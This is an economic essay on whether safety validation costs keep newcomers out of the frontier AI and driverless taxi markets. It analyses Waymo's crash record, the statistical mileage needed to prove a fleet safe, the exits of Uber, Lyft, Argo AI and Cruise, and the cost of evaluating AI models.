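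Refusing a customer can cost a developer sales. In late February 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the department's classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) cites this as an example of a wider problem, in which one company refuses on safety grounds and another is likely to step in. A departing Anthropic researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building despite their fears because of commercial pressure and "less responsible" competitors.

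But withholding a model from customers doesn't necessarily slow its developer's research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it had no plans to release an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic also said its staff used Model 2 and another model "heavily" for coding, agentic work (tasks the model carries out over many steps) and generating data. The company described Model 2 as one of many exploratory models it never meant to sell, so safety may not have been the reason for withholding it. Korinek and Vipra warn of a feedback loop in which the developer with the best internal model improves its next one faster. Rivals also can't distil a model they can't access. A developer that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue but might extend its technical lead.

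### Whether safety costs have stopped anyone

If safety work keeps newcomers out, it should have stopped some developers. But no AI developer seems to have said publicly that it abandoned a frontier model because it couldn't afford the safety work. The firms whose departures Korinek and Vipra describe were short of capital, and the delays reported in 2026 affected leading developers. Korinek and Vipra worry that heavy documentation and risk-management duties in Europe could burden startups, but even there, their examples of delayed releases come from Google and Anthropic.

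People who regard safety work as a moat can reasonably reply that a firm that never started leaves no record. Investors who expected a long and uncertain approval process would have funded something else, and the founders might now be building applications on somebody else's model. This could well be happening, but lists of existing developers can't confirm it. Comparing places or periods with different safety costs would give better evidence, because it could show whether more firms enter when those costs are lower.

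They can also point out that small barriers add up. Suppose a newcomer to Schmalensee's market must spend 0.09 on chips and staff, plus 0.01 each on testing, documentation and insurance. The total of 0.12 is more than the 0.111 it would earn, so it stays out. Removing any one of the three small costs would cut the total to 0.11, and the newcomer would enter. Each small cost looks harmless on its own, and a founder who gave up would probably blame the price of chips.

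The entrants that succeeded may also be unrepresentative. Amazon and Meta could afford almost any amount of safety work, and the Chinese developers may not have had the same safety costs as the American leaders. The index scores mostly measure ability, so a follower can catch up on them without matching the leaders' safety work. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, answered 46 percent of the questions on a factual test correctly, up from 33 percent for an earlier model. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted it didn't know, also rose, from 39 to 51 percent. If customers began to demand better evidence of safety and reliability, some followers might face a new barrier.

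### Where the two cases part

The evidence from AI so far fits the compute and capital explanation better, but it comes from a period when few customers or governments insisted on proof of safety. If they did insist, how much this would change depends partly on the cost of that proof. In the table of rising fixed costs, adding 10 percent for safety changed nothing, while adding 20 percent removed a competitor in the early years. The cost of evaluations as a share of training cost therefore matters a lot. For driverless cars, proof of safety could be a much larger share of total cost.

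The two sides also disagree about whether money can save a newcomer time. xAI's 17 months suggest that a rich newcomer can catch up quickly in ability. A newcomer can also gain experience by hiring a competitor's staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection. An operating record is harder to build quickly. A fleet ten times as large collects miles ten times as fast, but regulators may not allow a large fleet until a smaller one has a good record. The moat theory is most plausible where the law or customers require evidence that can only be gathered over time.

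Much also depends on which developers the rules cover. A duty that applies only above a compute threshold costs a startup nothing until it trains very large models, whereas a licence that every developer needs costs it money from the start. A rule that binds American developers but not companies that download Chinese models could hurt American incumbents and startups alike without affecting their foreign rivals.

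The size of the barrier also depends on how much of the work developers can share. Shared tests, data and standards would give newcomers some of what they might otherwise have to copy. But the leaders have less reason to share what is hardest to copy, such as private records of how their systems failed. Even with good shared tools, each developer still has to pay to test its own system.

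## How much driving it takes to prove a driverless car safe

A driverless car company can prove its safety most directly by showing a better crash record than human drivers have. How many miles that takes depends mostly on which crashes count. To prove that its cars are involved in fewer deaths, a company would need hundreds of millions of miles, which hardly any newcomer could afford before it had paying passengers. A newcomer as good as Waymo might need less than a million miles to prove that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes.

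### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a fleet's deaths occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The chance that it drives m miles without a death is then e^(−λm). Now let λ be the human death rate, and let m be the distance at which this chance is 5 percent. A fleet no safer than human drivers would rarely get that far without a death, so driving m miles without one is evidence, at 95 percent confidence, that a fleet's death rate is below the human one. Solving e^(−λm) = 0.05 gives m = −ln(0.05)/λ, or about 3/λ.

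In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, did this calculation for American roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing −ln(0.05), or about 2.996, by that rate gives 275 million miles. The paper's example fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would cover 100 × 24 × 365 × 25 = 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet, later Waymo's, had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

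The required mileage depends on the standard of proof. At 95 percent confidence, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death, or 435 million if there is one death during the test. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50 percent confidence for individual components, which would cut the 275 million miles to 64 million, while 99 percent confidence would raise it to 422 million. A fleet safer than human drivers can also fail the test. One with half the human death rate has only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74 percent chance.

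A record with no deaths shows only that the death rate is probably below some limit. To estimate the rate itself, a company has to count deaths. A count of x deaths typically varies by chance by about √x, so its 95 percent margin of error is 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. To bring that share down to 20 percent, x must be (1.96/0.2)² = 96. At the human death rate, the 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, which would take 400 years. Showing that a fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance that the test succeeds, takes 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't prove safety before release.

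The 11-billion-mile figure assumes a fleet only somewhat safer than human drivers. If the fleet's death rate is 80 percent below the human rate, about 580 million miles would probably be enough. Over that distance, human drivers would average 6.3 deaths and the fleet 1.3. Two or fewer deaths would be convincing evidence that the fleet is safer, and it would have an 87 percent chance of that result.

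### Counting more common crashes

Waymo (2026) estimated in June that a typical driver covering its 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta would have been in about 1.2 crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries. Dividing 2.996 by that rate, 0.22 per million miles, gives 13.5 million crash-free miles, which Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would drive in a little over seven months. Waymo's cars had no such crash in Atlanta, but 5.4 million miles is too few to prove much, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 30 percent chance of the same record.

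The table applies the formula to four kinds of event, using Kalra and Paddock's death rate and Waymo's human benchmarks for Atlanta.

| Event | Human rate | Miles needed with no such event | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death (whole US) | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Crash with serious or fatal injury (Atlanta) | 0.22 per million miles | 13.5 million | 7 months |
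| Crash in which an airbag deploys (Atlanta) | 2.77 per million miles | 1.1 million | 18 days |
| Crash with any reported injury (Atlanta) | 6.44 per million miles | 0.47 million | 8 days |

No real fleet avoids every injury crash, because other drivers run into it. Waymo's cars in Atlanta have 0.81 injury crashes per million miles. A newcomer with the same rate could still show in about 740,000 miles that it was safer than human drivers, and 100 cars could drive that far in 12 days. Human drivers would have 4.7 injury crashes over that distance, so one or none would be convincing evidence that the newcomer was safer, and it would have an 88 percent chance of that result.

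The required mileage also depends on location, and it is lower where human drivers crash more often. Human drivers have 0.39 serious or fatal crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets that Waymo uses, but only 0.10 in Phoenix. A company would therefore need to drive 7.7 million miles without such a crash in San Francisco and 30 million in Phoenix.

The seven-month estimate for Atlanta generously assumes that the cars never stop to charge or wait for a passenger, and that the human crash rate is known exactly. If the fleet had one serious crash, it would need 21 million miles, or nearly a year. The formula also assumes that crashes are independent, but a fault in shared software can stop many cars at once. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes such a failure in Wuhan, China, in April 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped all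 over the city, including on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed.

California's requirement of 100,000 test miles is far below any of these figures. A fleet ten times as dangerous as the human drivers in Waymo's cities would have an 81 percent chance of driving 100,000 miles without a serious crash. The requirement is too short to test statistically for serious harm, so the state has to rely mostly on the rest of the application.

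### Waymo's record so far

Waymo drove 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. It compares its crashes on surface streets, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
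|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

These rates imply three serious or fatal crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo calculates its benchmarks from police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, and weights them towards the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the injury-crash benchmark for the roughly one third of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

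Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They found 85 percent fewer serious injuries than with human drivers, 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 96 percent fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*. The mileage has since grown almost fivefold, and the results have held up.

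Waymo chose the method and supplied the mileage, so outside checks are useful. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers only the crashes in federal reports for 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, partly because nearly half the Waymos in these crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, because no federal rule requires companies to report mileage.

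Understanding AI reviewed reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long.

Waymo's comparison can miss some of the harm from such mistakes because it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. It does this to match police records, which don't count untouched vehicles. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison would leave out this crash both because nothing touched the Waymo and because it happened on a freeway. One such case hardly changes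 an 82 percent reduction, but the same method could make a newcomer whose cars often stopped in traffic look safer than it was.

Miles driven are also of little use as public evidence without crash data. Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash figures to judge them by.

### What the record can't yet show about deaths

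Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It does count deaths in its figures for serious injury or worse.

In the Insurance Institute's data, human drivers in Waymo's areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That is twice the rate Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and excludes freeways. At this rate, roughly 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in 50 million miles, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

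Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes. The difference would be significant at the 95 percent level if Waymo had been in none or one, but not if it had been in two. Understanding AI reports one death, of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a turning Waymo and was thrown into the path of another car. Since Waymo had only three crashes with serious injury or worse, it has probably been in one to three fatal crashes. Statistical significance may therefore depend on a single crash, and on a benchmark that doesn't match Waymo's routes exactly.

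### What else a safety case contains

Road miles prove little about the worst outcomes, so a developer has to support its safety case in other ways. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, lists many topics that a safety case for an automated vehicle should cover, and a developer that leaves one out must explain why it doesn't apply. The standard sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. An assessor independent of the developers then reviews the case. Once the cars are on the road, the company has to track measurements that would reveal mistaken assumptions in the safety case.

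Hazard analysis usually comes early in this work. Engineers list what could go wrong, trace the possible causes and decide what evidence would show that each is under control. A car might stop in a freeway lane because of a routing error, an outdated map or a lost connection to the remote staff, and a safeguard against one of these may do nothing about another. The analysis also has to cover cases where every part works as designed but the design doesn't suit the situation. In Arizona in November 2025, for example, a car designed to stay still after a crash did so with its wheel on a teenager's foot for more than eight minutes.

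Scenario tests put the car into particular situations, on a closed track or in a simulator, and compare its response with a standard. Waymo uses a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger, which is a higher standard than the average driver, who may be drunk or looking at a phone. Its researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who caused it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations provide some evidence about deaths, which Waymo's mileage doesn't yet, but their value depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the road. They also reveal little about mistakes that only software would make, because the original crashes all involved human drivers.

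Before releasing a new version, Waymo checks that its hardware, driving behaviour and operations meet set limits, called acceptance criteria. The company has published these criteria, but a newcomer would still have to meet them with its own car.

### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

In principle, a crash record describes only the software that produced it. But Waymo pools miles from all its releases, because splitting them by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison. About 37 percent of its miles date from the first half of 2026, so most of the record comes from older versions. Researchers who study other safety features, such as automatic braking, even pool data from different manufacturers' systems.

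Suppose a regulator counted only the miles that a company had driven with its current software. With the average human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles as the benchmark, a company would need to drive each new version 14.3 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could finish in under four weeks. The 100-car newcomer would need nearly eight months, and it would never finish if it updated its software more often than that. This rule would favour the company with the largest fleet even if the newcomer's cars were just as safe. Pooling miles across versions favours the incumbent too, though the newcomer's early miles would also still count after an update.

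Even with Waymo's mileage, it would take a long time to notice from crashes that an update had made the cars more dangerous. Waymo's cars have had about one serious crash for every 90 million miles. If an update made them five times as dangerous, they would have one every 18 million miles, or roughly every four and a half weeks, and would still be about four times as safe as human drivers. So simulation and scenario tests have to catch most such faults before release.

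A good overall record can also hide a specific fault. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo recalled the cars in June after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Waymo had also recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars drove past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the federal road safety regulator began investigating in November 2026 whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the installation. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so an unsuccessful fix might never show up in its crash rates.

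New hardware probably makes only some of the evidence obsolete. Different cameras and lasers produce different data, so engineers may have to convert old recordings or collect new ones, and repeat the tests of what the car can recognize. The list of hazards, the scenarios and the knowledge of how other road users behave should still apply.

Evidence also seems to carry over well from one city to another, at least for Waymo. Its rate of injury crashes stays between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five cities, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Its experience in Phoenix and San Francisco would have predicted its Atlanta results fairly well, but the company still had to drive in Atlanta to confirm them. At the end of 2025, Waymo left Atlanta out of its city comparisons for lack of miles. By March 2026 it had enough for significant results on airbag and injury crashes,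 though not on serious ones. None of the five cities gets much snow, so Waymo's record offers little evidence about winter driving in a city like Minneapolis. Quartz (2026) also reports that its cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped.

Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other companies, or to places where Waymo doesn't yet operate. A newcomer's first city is the hardest, because it has to prove its software safe without Waymo's record or results of its own from elsewhere. At first, a clean record over a few hundred thousand miles will reassure people about injuries but give them almost no evidence about deaths.

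## Why the driverless car industry consolidated

Between 2020 and 2024, Uber, Lyft, Ford and General Motors all gave up developing their own driverless taxis, and Waymo moved far ahead of the companies that stayed in. The four had spent heavily and saw no profit coming soon. Proving the cars safe was part of the expense, but collecting the evidence probably cost little compared with the engineering that came before it and the losses from running a new taxi service.

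### Three companies with rich owners

*Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article by Smith and Wansley, focuses on three American contenders, each backed by one of the world's most valuable corporations. Alphabet owns Waymo, Amazon owns Zoox, and Tesla runs its own service.

In October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 15 cities (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It had opened three of those cities, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, to the general public only that month (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and will pay for them partly with $5 billion it has just borrowed. It has also raised $16 billion from investors (Reuters, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, 2026).

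Tesla began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars. A crowd-sourced count in December 2026 found more than 1,300 (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Zoox has built a car without a steering wheel and has carried passengers free since 2025. In July 2026 federal regulators granted Zoox an exemption that lets it charge for rides once it has state and local approval (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). The exemption covers up to 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*).

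| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | About 4,000 (October 2026) | Over 1,300, by a crowd-sourced count (December 2026) | At most 2,500 new cars a year |
| Where | 15 cities in eight states | Mostly Texas and Florida | Las Vegas and San Francisco |
| Volume | Over 500,000 paid rides a week; 3.9 million driverless miles a week in spring | 558,000 driverless miles in its best week | Over 500,000 riders in total by July |

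In October Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Tesla's cars had just driven 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week, compared with 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Tesla's figure was from its best week ever, while Waymo's was its weekly average for April to June. Across all cities, Waymo was driving about seven times as far as Tesla.

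Waymo has about 87 percent of driverless miles and Tesla 13 percent, excluding Zoox's. If those miles define the market, its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 7,800, more than four times the level at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated. But passengers can also take an Uber or a Lyft, and in late 2025 Waymo had only 22 percent of ride-hailing trips within San Francisco, one of its strongest cities.

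### Four companies that left

Uber tested its driverless cars in Arizona, which placed few requirements on developers. In March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognized her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention and also criticized Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. Uber kept the project going for more than two years. In December 2020 it handed the project to the startup Aurora and invested $400 million in the company, receiving a minority stake in return.

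Lyft had no comparable crash, but it sold its driverless unit to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021, when it was under pressure to show shareholders a profit. Toyota paid for the staff and their work, so safety engineering isn't always a completely sunk cost.

In October 2022, Ford stopped funding Argo AI, a startup it had backed jointly with Volkswagen, saying that Argo had been unable to attract new investors. Ford moved the money to driver assistance, in which a person remains responsible for some or all of the driving. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, added that the company would not necessarily have to develop driverless technology itself.

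GM's subsidiary Cruise had got much further. It held every permit that California required and began deploying robotaxis in San Francisco in 2022. After one crashed with a fire engine in the summer of 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles made Cruise halve its fleet. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then moved off again with her pinned underneath. Cruise told regulators and the public about the collisions but left out the dragging. When the department learned about it, it suspended Cruise's permits because it judged the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented what happened. GM closed the robotaxi business 14 months after the October crash.

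The sums and stated reasons in the table come from the companies' announcements and reports from the time. The ratings are judgments of how strongly the circumstances point to each cause.

| | Uber (2020) | Lyft (2021) | Argo AI (2022) | Cruise (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money involved | $457 million on this and other advanced projects in 2018 alone | Sold for $550 million | Ford wrote off $2.7 billion | GM had spent over $10 billion since 2016 |
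| Stated reason | Concentrate on rides and delivery, and reach a profit | Save $100 million a year and reach a profit sooner | Profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off | Time and money needed to grow, in an increasingly competitive market |
| Cost of validation | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| A crash and how the company handled it | Moderate | None | None | Strong |
| Parent's appetite for losses | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
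| Weak ride economics | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |

The parent's appetite for losses is the only factor that is strong in all four columns. This is partly true by definition, since a parent that closes a business has lost patience with it, so the reasons it lost patience matter more. Ford and GM both cited the time and money still needed before the cars could earn a profit. Uber and Lyft needed savings quickly and would probably have cut any project that was years away from earning money.

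The crash and the cover-up probably determined when Cruise's service ended. Cruise had already passed the state's safety review, so the cost of passing it can't have stopped the service. But the suspension meant GM would have to pay to win back regulators' trust while Waymo kept expanding. In this case, Waymo's good safety record protected it mainly because its closest competitor had lost its own.

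### What the proof itself would have cost

A newcomer would need roughly 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its cars have fewer such crashes than human drivers. If it drove those miles in a year with 100 cars, the cars would cost $15 million at $150,000 each, and the miles would cost $14 million at $1 each. At Cruise's 2023 ratio of 1.5 operations workers per car, it would also need 150 workers, who would cost $15 million at $100,000 each. The total of $44 million is less than half a percent of what GM spent on Cruise. Even if new software forced the company to repeat all of this ten times, the total would be about 4 percent of GM's spending.

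Delay costs much more than the driving itself. GM expected to save over $1 billion a year by ending Cruise's robotaxi work. A fleet of 100 cars needs about eight months to drive 14 million miles, which at that rate would add nearly $700 million, about 15 times the cost of the driving. Some of that spending would still be useful, since the engineers would keep improving the software in the meantime.

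The estimate also leaves out the work of making the cars good enough to pass. Smith and Wansley point out that a system can handle routine driving and still not be acceptably safe, because the critical question is how it copes with situations nobody anticipated. Teaching a car to cope with them is both product development and safety engineering. If all of that counts as safety work, it could easily make up most of the billions that Ford and GM spent and explain a good deal of the consolidation, but if only collecting evidence counts, safety work explains very little. The companies didn't separate safety spending from other development spending in their announcements, and they might have struggled to do so in their own accounts.

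### Fixed costs, empty miles and the risk of a monopoly

Smith and Wansley consider the fixed, upfront cost of developing a safe driving system the most important cost of a robotaxi service. The other costs grow with the business. Each new city needs maps, depots and remote staff, each car needs sensors and computers, and each mile adds to the cost of electricity, cleaning and maintenance.

Waymo gives at least 26 million rides a year, so every $1 billion of annual fixed cost comes to about $38 a ride. If it reaches 20,000 cars and each gives as many rides as now, the figure falls below $8. A rival with a tenth of Waymo's present rides and the same fixed cost would have to recover $385 a ride. No passenger would pay that, so somebody has to cover the difference for years. Alphabet and Amazon have been willing to do this, but GM eventually stopped.

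Network effects, which make a service more valuable or cheaper to run as more people use it, add to this advantage. When a network gets more ride requests, each car has a shorter trip to its next passenger. If every mile costs $1 to drive, each mile with a passenger costs $2.50 when 60 percent of miles are empty and $1.67 when 40 percent are. A newcomer with few customers starts closer to $2.50 and must also charge low fares to attract more.

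Waymo's results suggest that this advantage isn't automatic. In September 2026 it gave a record of about 357,000 rides a week in California, yet nearly half its miles there carried no passenger, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Smith and Wansley cite an earlier figure of over 40 percent for San Francisco alone. The two figures cover different areas, so they don't establish a trend, but a growing fleet clearly hasn't eliminated the problem.

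Smith and Wansley conclude that the robotaxi market "could easily become a Waymo monopoly". Ride-hailing is already concentrated, with Uber and Lyft dividing most American cities between them. Their fares stay in check because people can drive or take a bus instead. If robotaxis replaced those alternatives, a monopolist could raise prices with little to stop it. Subscriptions could make it even harder for newcomers to compete. A newcomer that serves only part of a city can win single trips from the incumbent, but not customers who have already paid the incumbent for all their travel. Smith and Wansley would therefore ban contracts that lock riders in. They also want competition for safety reasons, because independently developed systems could one day back each other up.

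Monopoly is a risk but not a certainty. Driving systems could become cheap, or even open source, particularly if they need fewer sensors, simpler maps and less help from remote staff. A personal AI assistant that compares every company's cars and books the cheapest would make riders less dependent on any one app.

### Does California keep newcomers out?

Smith and Wansley favour open entry, in which any company may join the market, run as many cars as it likes, and sell its competitors' rides through shared software. They think open entry is compatible with a strict safety review. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles first reviews a company's testing record, and the commission that regulates taxi services then requires the department's permit for entry. In their view, this protects the public without reducing competition from responsible companies. Bryant Walker Smith discloses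 that he consults for the state.

The argument would be weak if the safety review kept out companies that were safe enough to operate. The rules probably do affect where Tesla operates. Most of its robotaxis run in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser, and Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* says that regulatory restrictions are limiting how fast Musk can expand. It is harder to say whether the rules exclude a company that is safe enough, because Tesla's public record is still short. Tesla has announced 10 million autonomous miles without saying how many had a safety monitor in the car. Even if all of them were driverless and free of serious crashes, human drivers with the average serious-crash rate for Waymo's cities would have a 12 percent chance of matching that record.

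In Arizona, by comparison, a company only has to give the state a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that its cars meet federal standards, can obey traffic law and can bring themselves to a safe state when something goes wrong. This attracted plenty of testing, including Uber's. But by mid-2026, neither Tesla nor Zoox was carrying the public without a driver in Phoenix, although Waymo had been driving there for years. If permits were the main obstacle, Phoenix should have had several competing services by then.

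Federal rules may have done more to hold back particular newcomers. A company that fits its equipment to an ordinary car, as Waymo does, can certify for itself that the car meets federal safety standards, but a company that leaves out the steering wheel may need an exemption. According to Smith and Wansley, the federal road safety agency was slow for years to consider exemption requests, and some companies withdrew theirs. The agency began to speed up in 2025. Zoox's new exemption still limits it to 2,500 cars a year, while Waymo plans to add 12,000 in 2027. This barrier comes from standards written for human drivers, and Waymo avoided it by using ordinary cars, regardless of its safety record.

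### Newcomers from China

Waymo's lead looks smaller outside the United States. In June 2026, the research firm Autnmy AI ranked Waymo first among robotaxi companies, followed by three Chinese companies, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, with Tesla fifth, according to Axios. The Chinese companies were offering paid rides across Europe, Asia and the Middle East with partners such as Uber, Lyft, Bolt and Grab. Outsiders can't fully check the ranking because its algorithm is proprietary. But 70 percent of the score depends on driverless operations, scale and revenue, which are at least the right things to count.

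Their success weakens the idea that years of accumulated safety work keep competitors out. It also shows how much hardware costs matter. Smith and Wansley report that Baidu says its robotaxi costs less than $30,000 to make, including the driving system, while Waymo's co-chief executive has said that the equipment on one of its cars can cost as much as $100,000. On a fleet of 20,000, a difference of $70,000 a car would total $1.4 billion.

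But the Chinese companies may not have had to meet the same standard of proof, and without Chinese crash figures it isn't possible to tell whether they overcame the safety barrier or faced a lower one. Besides safety rules, a national security rule also keeps them out of Waymo's home market. The US Commerce Department adopted it in January 2025, and it bars the sale of cars with Chinese driving software in the United States, starting with the 2027 model year.

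### A shortcut through end-to-end AI

Other companies hope to make much of Waymo's accumulated work unnecessary. A traditional driving system has separate parts that locate the car, recognize objects, predict what those objects will do, plan a path and operate the controls. In a "pure end-to-end" system, a single neural network turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration commands. Tesla, the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi are all developing end-to-end systems. Wayve says its software can apply what it has learned to situations that were not in its training, with only a fairly basic map. If this works, a company could enter a new city without mapping every street in detail, and might need far fewer engineers to deal with rare situations one at a time.

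Waymo answered in August 2026. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried these tools and found that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. Even the best AI models hallucinate, he said, and a car can't try again. He also defended detailed maps and the combination of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), challenging Tesla's reliance on cameras alone. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* describes the blog post behind the interview as an attempt to counter the belief that better AI makes safe driving quick to achieve.

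According to the same article, the safety standards Waymo wants the industry and regulators to adopt also suit its biggest advantage, a head start of many years of testing and driving data. This is the situation Salop and Scheffman describe, in which a dominant firm raises its rivals' costs at little cost to itself. Waymo could still be right, because it knows more than anyone about what goes wrong in large driverless fleets, but it also has a commercial reason to emphasize the problems its rivals haven't solved. A regulator could address this conflict by setting standards for results, such as crash rates, and letting companies choose their sensors and software. A rule that required lidar or detailed maps would protect Waymo even against a safer rival that didn't use them.

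The choice between the two designs is also less stark than in the public debate. Smith and Wansley note that some companies combine them, and they expect many systems to put a flexible learned model inside firm limits. Waymo itself has moved from many small specialized models to fewer, larger ones.

End-to-end systems could cut the cost of building a car that drives well without necessarily making it easier to prove the car safe, which would leave validation as a larger share of the remaining cost. The mileage needed to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers is the same whatever software it runs. A single network may even be harder to check by other means, because engineers can't test its parts separately, and retraining it to fix one fault could change how it behaves elsewhere. Tesla, at least, should have little trouble with the miles, since at the pace of its best week it would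 cover 14 million in about six months.

### How much four exits can tell

The cost of gathering evidence that a car was safe seems to have been a minor cause of the exits. The broader cost of making a car safe enough to deploy was probably a major cause, along with the cost of running taxis at a loss until there were enough of them. Newer AI might reduce the cost of making cars safe enough, so the moat theory may fit the next few years less well than it fits 2018 to 2024.

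Even this conclusion rests on only four companies, and the causes overlap. Argo AI closed without a serious crash, which suggests that weak economics and an impatient parent company might have been enough to end Cruise too. But Cruise was much further along than Argo, and nobody can know whether GM would have kept funding it if Cruise had told regulators the whole story. Companies also choose which reasons to announce, and a delayed market is easier to explain to shareholders than inadequate cars.

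Waymo's lead is just as hard to interpret. Waymo started early, has a rich and patient parent company, uses more sensors than Tesla and has a good safety record. Any of these might explain its lead, and there is no otherwise similar company that lacks just one of them to compare it with. The four companies that left also provide no evidence about startups that never raised the money to begin.

California may provide a cleaner test. Tesla has money, cars and a growing number of driverless miles, so it has most of what the companies in the table ran short of. If it applies to run a driverless service there, publishes a crash record as good as Waymo's and still waits years for a permit, the safety review would be the most likely reason.

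## What it costs to evaluate a frontier AI model

Running a new AI model through ten demanding public tests, eight times each, costs a developer about $112,000 in computing, while a driverless car company might spend about $44 million collecting evidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The AI tests cost roughly a tenth of one percent of a $100 million training run, so their computing cost can't explain why so few firms lead. Staff, secure test environments and delayed releases probably cost a leading developer far more, but public figures for them are scarce.

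### What developers pay for

A thorough evaluation has at least seven parts: designing the tests, measuring how well people do on them, running the model, repeating the runs, keeping the model in an isolated environment while it works, having experts probe it by hand for dangerous behaviour, and writing the developer's risk report or safety case.

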